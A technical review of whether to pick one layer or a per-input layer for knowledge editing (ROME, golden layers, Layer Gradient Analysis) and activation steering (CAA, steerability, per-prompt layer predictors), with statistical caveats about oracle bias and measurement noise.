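Choosing the layer separately for each input can greatly improve scores even when layer explains none of their variance. Suppose layer A scores 1.0 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the rest, while layer B does the reverse. Both average 0.8, so layer explains none of the variance, but a perfect choice for each input would raise the average to 1.0. A trace can also correlate with success at every layer without helping to choose one, as would happen if strong traces marked facts that were easy to edit at any layer.

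Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much choosing a layer for each fact could improve editing by editing each fact at every layer with a variant of ROME. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 1.000 with each fact's own best layer and 0.987 with the best single layer. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts where scores were further from the maximum, the accuracies were 0.890 and 0.826. These gains are upper limits, because finding each fact's best layer required trying them all.

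### Noise in the analysis

A weak correlation may mean that an analysis measures the wrong thing, or that it measures the right thing badly. If the errors in two measurements are unrelated, the correlation between them is

$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are their reliabilities. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that would recur if someone repeated it. Suppose the true correlation between an attribution score (an estimate of how much one part of the model contributes to an output) and edit success is 0.5. With reliabilities of 0.4 for the score and 0.8 for success, the observed correlation is only 0.28, and the variance explained falls from 25% to 8%.

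What counts as noise depends on the purpose of the analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact causal effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on a task about tracking names. The effects varied widely between inputs, and the fast approximations that researchers use in larger models added their own errors. In concept-level analysis, the variation between inputs is noise around the average, but input-specific analysis may need that variation to choose a location. Noise in input-specific analysis is whatever changes when someone analyses the same input again, for example with a different random corruption. Méloux and colleagues point out that a component's score depends on the corrupted input as well as the original, which is also true of causal tracing.

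Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompts built from different templates tend to activate different circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. If so, a location may change with the prompt's wording even when the measurement is accurate. That would be a problem for fact editing, where one edit has to work for every phrasing.

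Researchers can check reliability directly. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, splits the examples for each task in half, finds a circuit from each half and measures how far the two overlap. Random circuits overlapped by less than 7%, and every measured overlap was at least several times higher than chance. For Gemma-3-12B, stable results required far more examples on open-ended grading than on more structured tasks. For input-specific analysis, the equivalent check would be to repeat the analysis on the same input with new random noise.

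Low correlations are hard to interpret without such a check. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), scores from the attribution method RelP had a median rank correlation with measured ablation effects of only 0.18 in one model and 0.16 in another. Scores from another attribution method, integrated gradients, correlated more strongly, so the weak correlations are at least partly due to the choice of method.

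Noise probably doesn't account for the GPT-J result. Noise shrinks correlations towards zero but doesn't reverse them, and the reliabilities of the two measures would have to multiply to 0.01 to shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.05. The traces also had some predictive value in Fact Forcing, so they can't have been pure noise.

### Why averages can agree when single cases don't

Averaging removes much of this noise but also the differences between inputs. The trace of fact $f$ at layer $l$ is $t_{fl} = a_l + u_{fl}$ and its edit success is $s_{fl} = b_l + w_{fl}$, where $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the averages at that layer and $u_{fl}$ and $w_{fl}$ are the fact's deviations from them. Over 1,000 independent facts, the random part of each average is about 32 times smaller than a typical deviation. The two average curves can therefore match perfectly even if $u$ and $w$ are unrelated.

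This is how Meng and colleagues could find a good default layer by averaging traces, while Hase and colleagues learned almost nothing about individual edits from individual traces. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds the same kind of agreement as Meng and colleagues, since it compares traces averaged over facts with edits of 500 facts in a single batch.

### The best of many layers

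An oracle choice has the opposite problem: it treats every difference between layers on a single input as something a selector could use. Suppose that 32 layers are equally good on average, and that an input's score at each layer varies independently around the same mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that a given score is less than two standard deviations above the mean is 0.977, so the chance that all 32 are is $0.977^{32} \approx 0.48$. The expected best is

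$$E[\max] \approx \mu + 2.07\,\sigma$$

An oracle would therefore beat any fixed layer by about two standard deviations, even though no predictor could do better than a fixed layer. With 40 layers, the oracle's advantage would be 2.16 standard deviations. Scores at neighbouring layers are usually similar, which reduces this advantage. If 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, it would be about 1.4 standard deviations.

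Computer scientists who choose among algorithms for each problem have encountered this bias. They call the best fixed algorithm the "single best solver" and the oracle the "virtual best solver". In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown consider a portfolio of identical copies of one randomised program. If its running time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of 20 copies averages 35 seconds, even though no copy is better than another. They also ran 21 real randomised solvers 50 times each on 50 logic problems. Choosing the solver with the best average on each problem, instead of the best single run, removed about 15% of the apparent gap between the oracle and the best fixed solver.

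Steering scores are slightly different because steerability is calculated from the model's probabilities. Repeating the calculation with the same prompt and vector gives essentially the same result, so an oracle's gain is real for that prompt. But the gain may depend on incidental details of wording that no selector could anticipate.

In *Where to Steer*, the oracle layer beat the fixed layer by 55% on average in a 32-layer Llama model and by 86% in a 40-layer Qwen model. Chance could supply much of an oracle's advantage. The fixed-layer mean in Llama was 1.259, so if all 32 layers were equally good, independent variation with a standard deviation of about 0.33 could produce the whole 55%. The layers clearly weren't equally good, because the best layer was an average of 3.8 layers from the fixed one, and random choice would put it an average of at least 8 away.

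The bias makes input-specific selection look more promising, but it also makes actual selectors look worse. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) uses a scale on which 0 is the oracle and 1 is the best fixed choice. For scores where higher is better, this is

$$\frac{m_{oracle} - m_{selector}}{m_{oracle} - m_{fixed}}$$

The trained selector in *Where to Steer* raised mean steerability from 1.259 to 1.502 in Llama and from 1.493 to 1.675 in Qwen. Applying the average oracle gains to these means puts the selector at roughly 0.65 and 0.86 on the scale, so it closed about 35% and 14% of the gap. If no selector could close the whole gap, it closed a larger share of the part that can be closed. The gain over the fixed layer on new inputs is safer to compare because it doesn't depend on the oracle.

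### A depth effect that came from spaces

Even a replicated difference between early and late layers can come from the test data. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a common type of experiment, in which researchers disturb the early or late layers and compare the loss of accuracy on two collections of text. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with solutions, and Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. They disturbed the first or last third of the layers by moving the activations 20% of the way towards their average, then scored the model's prediction of the token three places ahead.

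If $D$ is the accuracy lost, $E$ and $L$ are the early and late layers, and $M$ and $W$ are the mathematics and Wikipedia texts, their measure is

$$[D_E(M) - D_E(W)] - [D_L(M) - D_L(W)]$$

A positive value looks like evidence that early layers specialise in mathematics. It was positive in all five models they audited. They then broke the effect down by type of target token in three of them:

| Targets included | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
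|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

Whitespace made up 8–10% of the targets in the mathematics texts but under 3% in the Wikipedia texts. In the mathematics texts, disturbing the late layers made a single space the model's top prediction at 70–91% of positions, whatever the right answer was, which raised accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to 79–95%. The apparent early-layer specialisation came from late-layer damage that happened to produce a common right answer. Repeating the experiment on more models didn't reveal this because the texts contained a similar mix of tokens each time.

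Li and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind with a different disturbance and ordinary next-token prediction. Content words gave a positive value in five models, but the undisturbed models already predicted more of these words correctly in the mathematics texts, so more correct predictions could become wrong there. After Li and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimates ranged from −0.003 to +0.003, and every confidence interval included zero.

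Hase and colleagues edited the same facts at every layer, so a different mix of targets can't explain their layer effect. Differences in targets are more likely to affect comparisons of the best steering layer for different concepts, because each concept usually has its own prompts and answers. For example, a difference between the best layers for refusal and toxicity could partly reflect the tokens used to score them.

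## One editing layer for all facts

Hase and colleagues found that a fact's causal trace barely predicts where an edit will work in GPT-J. Facts might have different best layers that tracing fails to find, or one layer might work for nearly all of them. Datta and colleagues tested this by editing every fact at every layer. Using a single layer for all facts usually came within about two percentage points of using the best layer for each fact, but it did clearly worse on long biographical statements in two of the three models.

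### Each fact's best layer against the best single layer

Datta and colleagues call a layer golden if editing every fact in a test set at that layer works about as well overall as editing each fact at its own best layer. They set no threshold for "about as well", so the size of the difference in performance matters more than whether a layer counts as golden.

They searched for these layers with R-ROME, a version of ROME designed to be more stable over repeated edits. They compared each fact's highest score at any layer with its score at the layer that did best on average. Editing each of the roughly 1,000 zsRE test facts at all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL requires about 48,000 edits.

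The score was rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. The table shows the average score when each fact is edited at its own best layer, then the average when every fact is edited at the best single layer. WikiRecent is a dataset of recent facts.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
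| zsRE | 1.0000 / 0.9993 | 0.9691 / 0.9667 | 0.9997 / 0.9763 |
| WikiBio | 0.8897 / 0.8256 | 1.0000 / 0.9912 | 0.9296 / 0.8538 |
| WikiRecent | 0.9974 / 0.9887 | 0.9897 / 0.9792 | 0.9991 / 0.9789 |
| CounterFact | 1.0000 / 0.9871 | 1.0000 / 0.9995 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 |

On a fifth dataset, WikiCounterfact, the best single layer scored 0.954 in GPT-2 XL, 0.992 in Llama 2 and 0.942 in Gemma 3. In six of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, a t-test found no significant difference between using one fixed layer and using each fact's own best layer. The test isn't very informative, because a fact's own best layer can't score lower than the fixed layer on that fact. The true difference is therefore zero only if no fact scores higher at another layer, and whether the test detects a difference depends partly on the number of facts. Because each fact's best layer is an oracle choice, the gaps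 are upper limits on the gain from choosing a layer for each fact.

Two models can score similarly with a fixed layer but differ in how much they would gain from choosing a layer for each fact. On zsRE, the best single layer in Llama 2 falls 3.3 points short of a perfect score, and choosing a layer for each fact would recover only 0.2 of those points, so most of the remaining errors are unrelated to the choice of layer. In Gemma 3, the shortfall is 2.4 points, and choosing a layer for each fact would recover nearly all of it.

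The WikiBio gaps are much larger, at 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma 3. WikiBio edits insert long statements. For example, after a prompt introducing the writer Eleanor Arnason, the model has to produce a whole sentence about her best-known novel and its awards. Editing at many different layers can get a short answer entirely right, so those layers score the same. A long sentence may be partly right at every layer, so scores can differ more between layers, whether the differences are real or accidental.

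Even on WikiBio, finding a better fixed layer improves the score more than choosing a layer for each fact. The layer picked by averaged causal tracing (which Datta and colleagues call causal mediation analysis) scored 0.689 in GPT-2 XL and 0.682 in Gemma 3. The best single layer scored 14 and 17 points higher, respectively, roughly twice what choosing a layer for each fact could add beyond that.

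Several layers often do about equally well, although the term "golden layer" suggests that one is special. On WikiRecent in Llama 2, layer 12 scored 0.978 and layer 19 scored 0.979. On CounterFact in Gemma 3, layer 8 scored 0.994 and layer 35 scored 1.000. Datta and colleagues observe that most facts share the same best layer. This doesn't mean that other layers are worse, because with scores this high, many facts must have several layers tied for best.

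Some layers are clearly bad places to edit. Three layers picked at random averaged 0.854 on zsRE in GPT-2 XL and 0.820 in Gemma 3. In Llama 2, however, random layers averaged 0.958, within a percentage point of the best single layer.

### Choosing the layer on other facts

The best single layers in the table have an unfair advantage, because Datta and colleagues chose them using the same facts they tested them on. They therefore set aside about a tenth of each dataset as a proxy set, tried every layer on it and used the best one for the remaining facts. The proxy set had about 100 facts for zsRE and only 30 for WikiBio.

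Choosing the layer on a proxy set found the best test layer in only three of the fifteen cases, but rewrite accuracy was on average just 0.7 points lower than with the best layer. The largest loss was on zsRE in Gemma 3, where the proxy set led to layer 27, which scored 0.933 on the test facts, compared with 0.976 for layer 18. That loss of 4.4 points is larger than the 2.3 points that choosing a layer for each fact could add.

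They also chose the layer on one dataset and tested it on another. Across the sixty combinations, rewrite accuracy differed by an average of 1.8 points from that of the layer chosen with the test dataset's own proxy set. More than half of the total difference came from tests on WikiBio. In Gemma 3, the layers chosen on zsRE and CounterFact scored 0.705 and 0.681 on WikiBio, compared with 0.852 for the layer chosen on WikiBio. In Llama 2, the layer chosen on CounterFact scored 0.840 on WikiBio, compared with 0.984 for the layer chosen on WikiBio.

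CounterFact is probably a poor dataset for choosing a layer because so many layers score almost perfectly on it. But a layer chosen on another dataset sometimes did better than the one chosen on the test dataset's own proxy set. In Gemma 3, the layer chosen on WikiBio scored 0.975 on zsRE, while the layer chosen on the zsRE proxy set scored 0.933.

Datta and colleagues conclude that golden layers depend on the model but not on the data. The evidence that they depend on the model is good. Depending on the dataset, the best layer for rewriting was between 15 and 19 in GPT-2 XL, between 4 and 19 in Llama 2 and between 13 and 35 in Gemma 3. The GPT-2 XL range includes layer 18, where Meng and colleagues had found that ROME edits generalised best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* likewise found that default layers from earlier work didn't transfer reliably across its four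 models, and tested every window of four neighbouring layers in each. The claim that golden layers don't depend on the data is too strong, given the losses on WikiBio, and an editor who wants to insert long statements should use long statements to choose the layer.

### Layer Gradient Analysis

Trying all 48 layers on 100 proxy facts takes 4,800 edits. Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), the method that Datta and colleagues propose, estimates the best layer without making any. It relies on gradients, which measure how the model's error on a text would change if each weight changed slightly. The procedure is:

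1. Take a proxy set of prompts $Q_i$, each with the model's old answer $K_i$ and the desired new answer $K_i'$.
2. Compute the gradient of the error $\ell$ on the prompt with its old answer, and keep the part belonging to each layer's MLP weights, $\theta_L$.
3. Do the same for the prompt with its new answer.
4. For each layer, multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. Then add these totals over all the prompts.
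5. Discard layers whose scores are outliers, and choose the highest-scoring layer that remains.

Leaving aside the outlier rule, the chosen layer is

$$G^* = \arg\max_{L} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i)^\top \, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i')$$

To see what the product measures, suppose that someone changes layer $L$ by a small gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the new answer. The error on the old answer then changes by approximately

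$$-\eta \, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i)^\top \, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i')$$

A large positive score therefore means that a step towards the new answer also makes the old answer more likely, which is an odd thing to look for when the aim is to replace one with the other. A high score may only mean that the layer's weights strongly affect any answer to the prompt. Datta and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of the layer's role in the interaction between old and new knowledge. The formula doesn't guarantee that a ROME edit will work at the chosen layer, so the evidence for LGA has to come from experiments.

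By default, the outlier rule removes any layer whose score lies more than one interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) above or below that middle half, so it can reject even the layer with the highest raw score. Datta and colleagues halved this margin for some of the harder editing tasks.

LGA ran about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer with R-ROME in GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing saved much less time, especially on long prompts. On WikiBio, it took about as long as trying every layer.

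The table compares rewrite accuracy for layers chosen by tracing, by LGA and by trying every layer. Each method uses the proxy set to choose one layer and then uses that layer for every test fact.

| Model and dataset | Averaged tracing | LGA | Every layer tried on proxy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 0.9665 | 0.9851 | 0.9962 |
| Llama 2 7B, zsRE | 0.9587 | 0.9625 | 0.9650 |
| Gemma 3 12B, zsRE | 0.8581 | 0.9535 | 0.9328 |
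| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.6894 | 0.7484 | 0.8256 |
| Llama 2 7B, WikiBio | 0.8818 | 0.9560 | 0.9835 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WikiBio | 0.6817 | 0.8124 | 0.8538 |

LGA beats tracing in every row, but trying every layer beats LGA in five of the six. On WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, LGA recovers less than half of the difference between the traced layer and the best one. The 30-fact sweep that does better takes 1,440 edits but only has to be done once per model. For anyone who can run that many edits, LGA's speed isn't much of an advantage.

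Datta and colleagues also compared LGA with SaLEM, an earlier gradient method introduced in *Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers* (2024). SaLEM uses only the gradient for the new answer and was also far faster than tracing. On four of the datasets in GPT-2 XL, LGA's overall score, an average of the available measures, was about 2% higher than tracing's and 32% higher than SaLEM's. On the remaining dataset, WikiRecent, SaLEM did slightly better than LGA with all three editing methods tested. On a set of longer, unstructured texts, LGA had the lowest overall score in Gemma 3, at 0.364, compared with 0.384 for tracing and 0.472 for SaLEM.

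Including the old answer also helps less consistently than the averages suggest. On WikiBio, Datta and colleagues tried a version of LGA that uses only the size of the new answer's gradient. In Llama 2 and Gemma 3, it gave exactly the same scores as full LGA. In GPT-2 XL, it gave the same poor scores as SaLEM, with a rewrite accuracy of 0.406 against 0.748 for full LGA. In this test, therefore, only the GPT-2 XL result supports their claim that the interaction between old and new answers is important.

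LGA computes a gradient for each fact at each layer, as input-specific analysis would. It then adds these gradients over the proxy set before comparing layers, so quirks of individual facts tend to cancel. All the results above use this sum, so they support using attribution to find a fixed layer, but they don't show that a fact's own gradients can identify the best layer for that fact. Facts with large gradients also count for more in the sum, and Datta and colleagues suggest that future work make the method more robust to extreme gradients.

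### Paraphrases, unrelated facts and reasoning

A layer chosen for rewriting may not be best for everything else an edit should do. Datta and colleagues scored rewrite accuracy on paraphrased prompts, and locality, the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that the edit leaves unchanged. They also scored portability, which on zsRE measures whether the model can use the new fact in questions that need one further step of reasoning. The best single layer on zsRE depended on the measure:

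| Model | Rewriting | Paraphrases | Locality | Portability | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19 | 17 | 47 | 29 | 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 40 | 11 | 22 | 19 |

The locality result for GPT-2 XL is misleading as advice because layer 47, counting from zero, is the last layer, where ROME hardly changes anything. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* had the same problem in its layer sweep, where the windows that did least damage to neighbouring facts tended not to make the edit properly. It therefore left that damage out of the ranking and used success on edited prompts and paraphrases.

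In Gemma 3, the choice between LGA's layer and the traced layer is a trade-off. LGA's layer scored higher on rewriting (0.954 against 0.858) and paraphrases (0.880 against 0.704), but lower on locality (0.774 against 0.942). LGA's layer averaged 0.782 over the four measures, and the traced layer averaged 0.751. Layer 19, which is next to the best layer for rewriting, was a better compromise with an average of 0.826, but LGA did not select it.

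Layer choice can also affect paraphrases more than rewriting, so testing only rewriting can understate its effect. In Llama 2, LGA's layer beat the random layers by half a point on rewriting but by nearly nine points on paraphrases.

Transfer between datasets is also weaker in Gemma 3 when the score includes the other measures. On zsRE, the layer chosen by average score on CounterFact scored 0.756, compared with 0.826 for the layer chosen using the zsRE proxy set. Transfer from zsRE to CounterFact lost about six points.

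The best single layer scored only 0.30 to 0.67 on portability, depending on the model and dataset. Choosing a better fixed layer doesn't seem to be enough to make a model reason reliably from an edited fact.

Datta and colleagues chose each fact's best layer by rewrite accuracy. For the other measures, they compared fixed layers only with each other. The near-ties between fixed and individual choices are therefore evidence only about rewriting, and none of these results show whether different facts need different layers for paraphrases or reasoning.

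### Editors that choose layers for each fact

Several recent editing methods choose layers separately for each fact. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) assumes that different knowledge resides in different layers. Its method finds the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the fact, adjusted for the size of the layer's weights, and edits that layer and its two neighbours. If editing the same few layers works for nearly every fact, a strong response is not obviously a reason to choose a layer.

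*HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a selector that picks a small set of layers for each fact. Over 2,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3 8B, the selector picked some layers, such as layer 13, more than 88% of the time. It also favoured layers 20 and 24 for music and 14 and 15 for diseases, though this comparison used only 32 facts. The selected layers beat random ones, but that is a weak baseline because always using the most popular layers might also beat random choice.

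*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, using Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text. It tested three ways of choosing which layers to edit: always using the last three, using those picked by causal tracing, and choosing for each input. The differences were small, and no method did best on every measure. Choosing for each input succeeded most often on the edited examples (96.0%, against 95.2% for traced layers and 94.8% for the last three). It did worst on the standard measure of generalisation (91.1%, against 93.3% for traced layers and 93.1% for the last three) and came last by a small margin on locality. On a further generalisation measure, it beat the traced layers by 1.2 points.

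Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result for choosing layers by fact. In *LOKI*, they made 1,000 edits one after another in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their method scores every layer in a single run of the model, giving high scores to layers whose activations depend strongly on the model's final-layer output and weakly on the input. It then edits the highest-scoring layers. To test the layer selection separately, they replaced it with the fixed layers of AlphaEdit, an established method for long sequences of edits. In a version without their extra training penalty, choosing layers for each fact raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.88. Most of the gain was on paraphrases, where accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.87.

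The fixed layers in that test were early layers taken from previous work, not the best layers found by a sweep. LOKI mostly chose later layers, so the comparison changed the typical depth as well as how layers were chosen. Some or all of the gain may come from editing later in the model. Yoon and colleagues found layer 1 best for single ROME edits in Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the best depth also depends on the editing method or the number of edits.

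Choosing a layer for each fact may still be more useful for long sequences of edits than for the single edits in the golden-layer comparison. Each new edit can damage earlier ones, and a layer that works well for one edit may work badly after hundreds. Datta and colleagues tested sequences of only ten edits. On zsRE in Gemma 3, rewrite accuracy after the ten edits was 0.489 with LGA's layer and 0.650 with the traced layer, although LGA's layer had been nearly ten points better for single edits. Ten facts are too few for a reliable ranking, but the reversal is a reason to choose the layer under the same sequence of edits that the model will undergo in use.

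## Choosing a steering layer for each input

Using a fixed layer loses little performance in most fact editing, but it seems to lose more in steering. The main evidence is *Where to Steer* by Gadgil, Lin and Lee, which tested steering towards 13 behaviours in two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The best layer for each prompt, chosen in hindsight, beat the best fixed layer for each behaviour by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. A small network given only the prompt achieved part of this gain. The network used no analysis of how the steered model processes the prompt, so the result supports adapting the layer to the input but doesn't show that doing so requires such analysis.

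### Two ways of making the vector

Most of these experiments use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). CAA uses the usual method of averaging differences in activations, taken from hundreds of multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. The researcher runs each question twice, once ending in "A" and once in "B", and subtracts the activations at the letter's position. Because the two texts differ only in that token, the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the question.

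Panickssery and colleagues tested steering at every layer for seven behaviours. The effect peaked at similar depths for all seven, around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version, so using a single layer for each model looked reasonable.

CAA adds the same vector for every prompt, while Learn-to-Steer (L2S), a method from *Learning to Steer* (2025), predicts a different vector for each one. A small network takes the activation at the prompt's last token in one layer and outputs a vector to add at another layer. Gadgil and colleagues trained it to predict the difference between the model's activations for the prompt's two possible answers. L2S was designed for models that handle images as well as text, and its original version adapts the vector to each prompt but keeps the layer fixed.

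### Calculating steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, defined the measure of steerability that later papers use. For one prompt, let $m(\alpha)$ be the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the other answer when the steering strength is $\alpha$. They measure $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line. Because the strengths average zero and their squares add up to 7, the slope of that line (the steerability) is

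$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\alpha} \alpha\, m(\alpha)$$

Suppose that a prompt gives these values:

| Strength $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference $m(\alpha)$ | −2.4 | −1.6 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 10.5, so steerability is 1.5. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the target answer by about $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$.

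The slope does not depend on the model's preference without steering. If another prompt has the same slope but an unsteered preference of −6, the preference is still −3.75 at the highest strength, and the model still gives the wrong answer. High steerability means that the vector changes the preference a lot, but not necessarily enough to change the answer.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues applied CAA to 40 datasets in the same two models and calculated steerability for individual prompts, whereas earlier work had reported averages. The slopes varied widely. Every behaviour had some prompts with negative slopes. They call these prompts anti-steerable because the vector pushes the model away from the target. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable. The average can still be positive in such cases. For example, if half of the prompts have a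 slope of 3 and half have a slope of −1, the mean is 1.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced their data so that the target answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. Many vectors still worked better when the target was one option rather than the other, and which option worked better differed between datasets. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

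Tan and colleagues steered at layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen throughout, because a sweep had found nearly the same best layer for many datasets. When they repeated the sweep on the datasets that were hardest to steer, the best layer was almost always the same, so they concluded that a poor choice of layer didn't explain the low scores.

But that sweep compared averages over prompts, so layer 13 could have had the best average even if some prompts respond best at earlier layers and others at later ones.

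### The best layer for each prompt

Gadgil and colleagues tested this by steering each prompt at every layer. Their 13 behaviours, which include openness, short-sightedness and willingness to accept a new goal, come from the same collection that Tan and colleagues used. Each behaviour has 1,000 examples, split into 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing.

The best layer for a prompt was on average 6.5 layers away from the fixed layer in Qwen and 3.8 in Llama. For a typical behaviour, 24 of Llama's 32 layers and 35 of Qwen's 40 were the best choice for at least one training prompt. As with any oracle choice, picking the best of many layers inflates the gains.

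They also built a tiny model to show how the best layer can depend on the input. It has four possible input tokens and two layers at which to steer. For the first token, steering at layer 1 raises the score for the target behaviour from 1 to 3, while steering at layer 2 lowers it to 0. For the second token, steering at layer 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 6.

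The difference comes from a function between the two layers that turns negative numbers into zero. The steering vector changes two numbers in the activation, and only the first change reliably helps. With the first token, the second number is far below zero at layer 1, so the function removes the unhelpful change. Steering at layer 2 happens after the function, so the change remains. With the second token, that number is positive and passes through the function unaltered. Real transformers have many non-linear steps like this one, so one layer is unlikely to be best for every prompt. The example doesn't show how much the differences matter in practice.

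### Predicting the layer from the prompt

Gadgil and colleagues predict the layer as follows:

1. Steer each training prompt at every layer and record the layer with the highest steerability.
2. Convert the prompt into 3,072 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a vector.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the best layer from those numbers.
4. For a new prompt, steer at the layer that the network predicts.

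They trained a separate network for each behaviour and each steered model. The baseline was again the best fixed layer for each behaviour.

| Measure | Llama, fixed | Llama, predicted | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, mean steerability | 1.259 | 1.502 | 1.493 | 1.675 |
| CAA, prompts with a positive slope | 75.4% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| L2S, mean steerability | 2.098 | 2.363 | 1.888 | 2.071 |
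| L2S, prompts with a positive slope | 89.9% | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.8% |

With CAA, predicting the layer raised mean steerability for all 13 behaviours in both models. The average gain was 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen.

These gains are about 35% and 14% of the oracle gains, but these shares are rough because the percentages may have been averaged differently. For example, if the best layers raise steerability from 2.0 to 2.4 for one behaviour and from 0.2 to 0.5 for another, the average percentage gain is 85%, but mean steerability rises by only 32%. If Gadgil and colleagues averaged percentages across behaviours to get their oracle figures, the predictor recovered a larger share than these figures suggest.

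Adapting the vector to each input helped more than adapting the layer. L2S at a fixed layer scored higher than CAA at a predicted layer in both models. In Llama, switching from CAA to L2S added 0.84 to mean steerability, while predicting the layer for CAA added 0.24. Adapting both gave the highest scores in the table.

Gadgil and colleagues call the predictor's accuracy moderate and suspect that it had too little training data, since there are only 400 training prompts per behaviour and some layers were best for just one prompt. A wrong prediction could still help, because steering each prompt at its second- or third-best layer beat the fixed layer on average, though steering at its fourth-best did not.

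They then simplified the task by relabelling each training prompt with whichever of its top two or three layers was most often the best for other prompts. This left fewer layers to predict and raised mean steerability slightly further, to 1.538 in Llama and 1.747 in Qwen. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing among a moderate number of common layers, and finding each prompt's exact best layer seems to matter less.

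### A text embedding instead of a trace

The embedding model doesn't receive the steered model's activations as input. The layer labels come from steering that model at each layer and scoring the result, without investigating where it represents the behaviour. The predictor may learn, for example, that steering works better at layer 11 than at layer 13 for prompts about one subject, without any explanation of why.

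Gadgil and colleagues compared the OpenAI embedding with activations from the steered model, and the embedding gave better predictions for every behaviour. However, they took those activations only from the model's first layer, where little processing has happened. Embeddings from BERT, a much older and freely available model, also worked, though less well than OpenAI's. With BERT, mean steerability using CAA was 1.415 in Llama and 1.588 in Qwen.

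Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) made a more useful comparison in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*. They tested two versions of a similar predictor on yes/no questions about six traits, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. One version used a prompt embedding. The other used 166 measurements from an ordinary run of the steered model, including how far each layer's activation already pointed along the steering vector. The embedding version ranked the layers as well or better in most cases.

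A smaller set of measurements from the unsteered model did slightly better than the embedding in Aya, by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, but six traits were too few to establish a difference. None of these measurements used causal tracing or a similar method. A proper analysis of each prompt might still pick better layers than an embedding does, but neither paper tested one.

### Shifted prompts

A predictor trained on one kind of prompt could fail when the wording changes. Gadgil and colleagues checked this by adding an instruction for or against the target behaviour, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology", without retraining the predictor. The table gives mean steerability with CAA.

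| Added instruction | Llama, fixed | Llama, predicted | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message, for | 1.422 | 1.821 | 1.427 | 1.685 |
| System message, against | 1.503 | 1.902 | 1.143 | 1.472 |
| User message, for | 1.140 | 1.674 | 1.295 | 1.454 |
| User message, against | 1.028 | 1.172 | 0.939 | 1.154 |

On the shifted prompts, the predictor beat the fixed layer in all eight comparisons, and in six of them the gain was larger than with the original prompts. This is good evidence that the predictor is robust, but weaker evidence that each shifted prompt needs its own layer, because a new fixed layer chosen on the shifted prompts might have recovered some of the gain.

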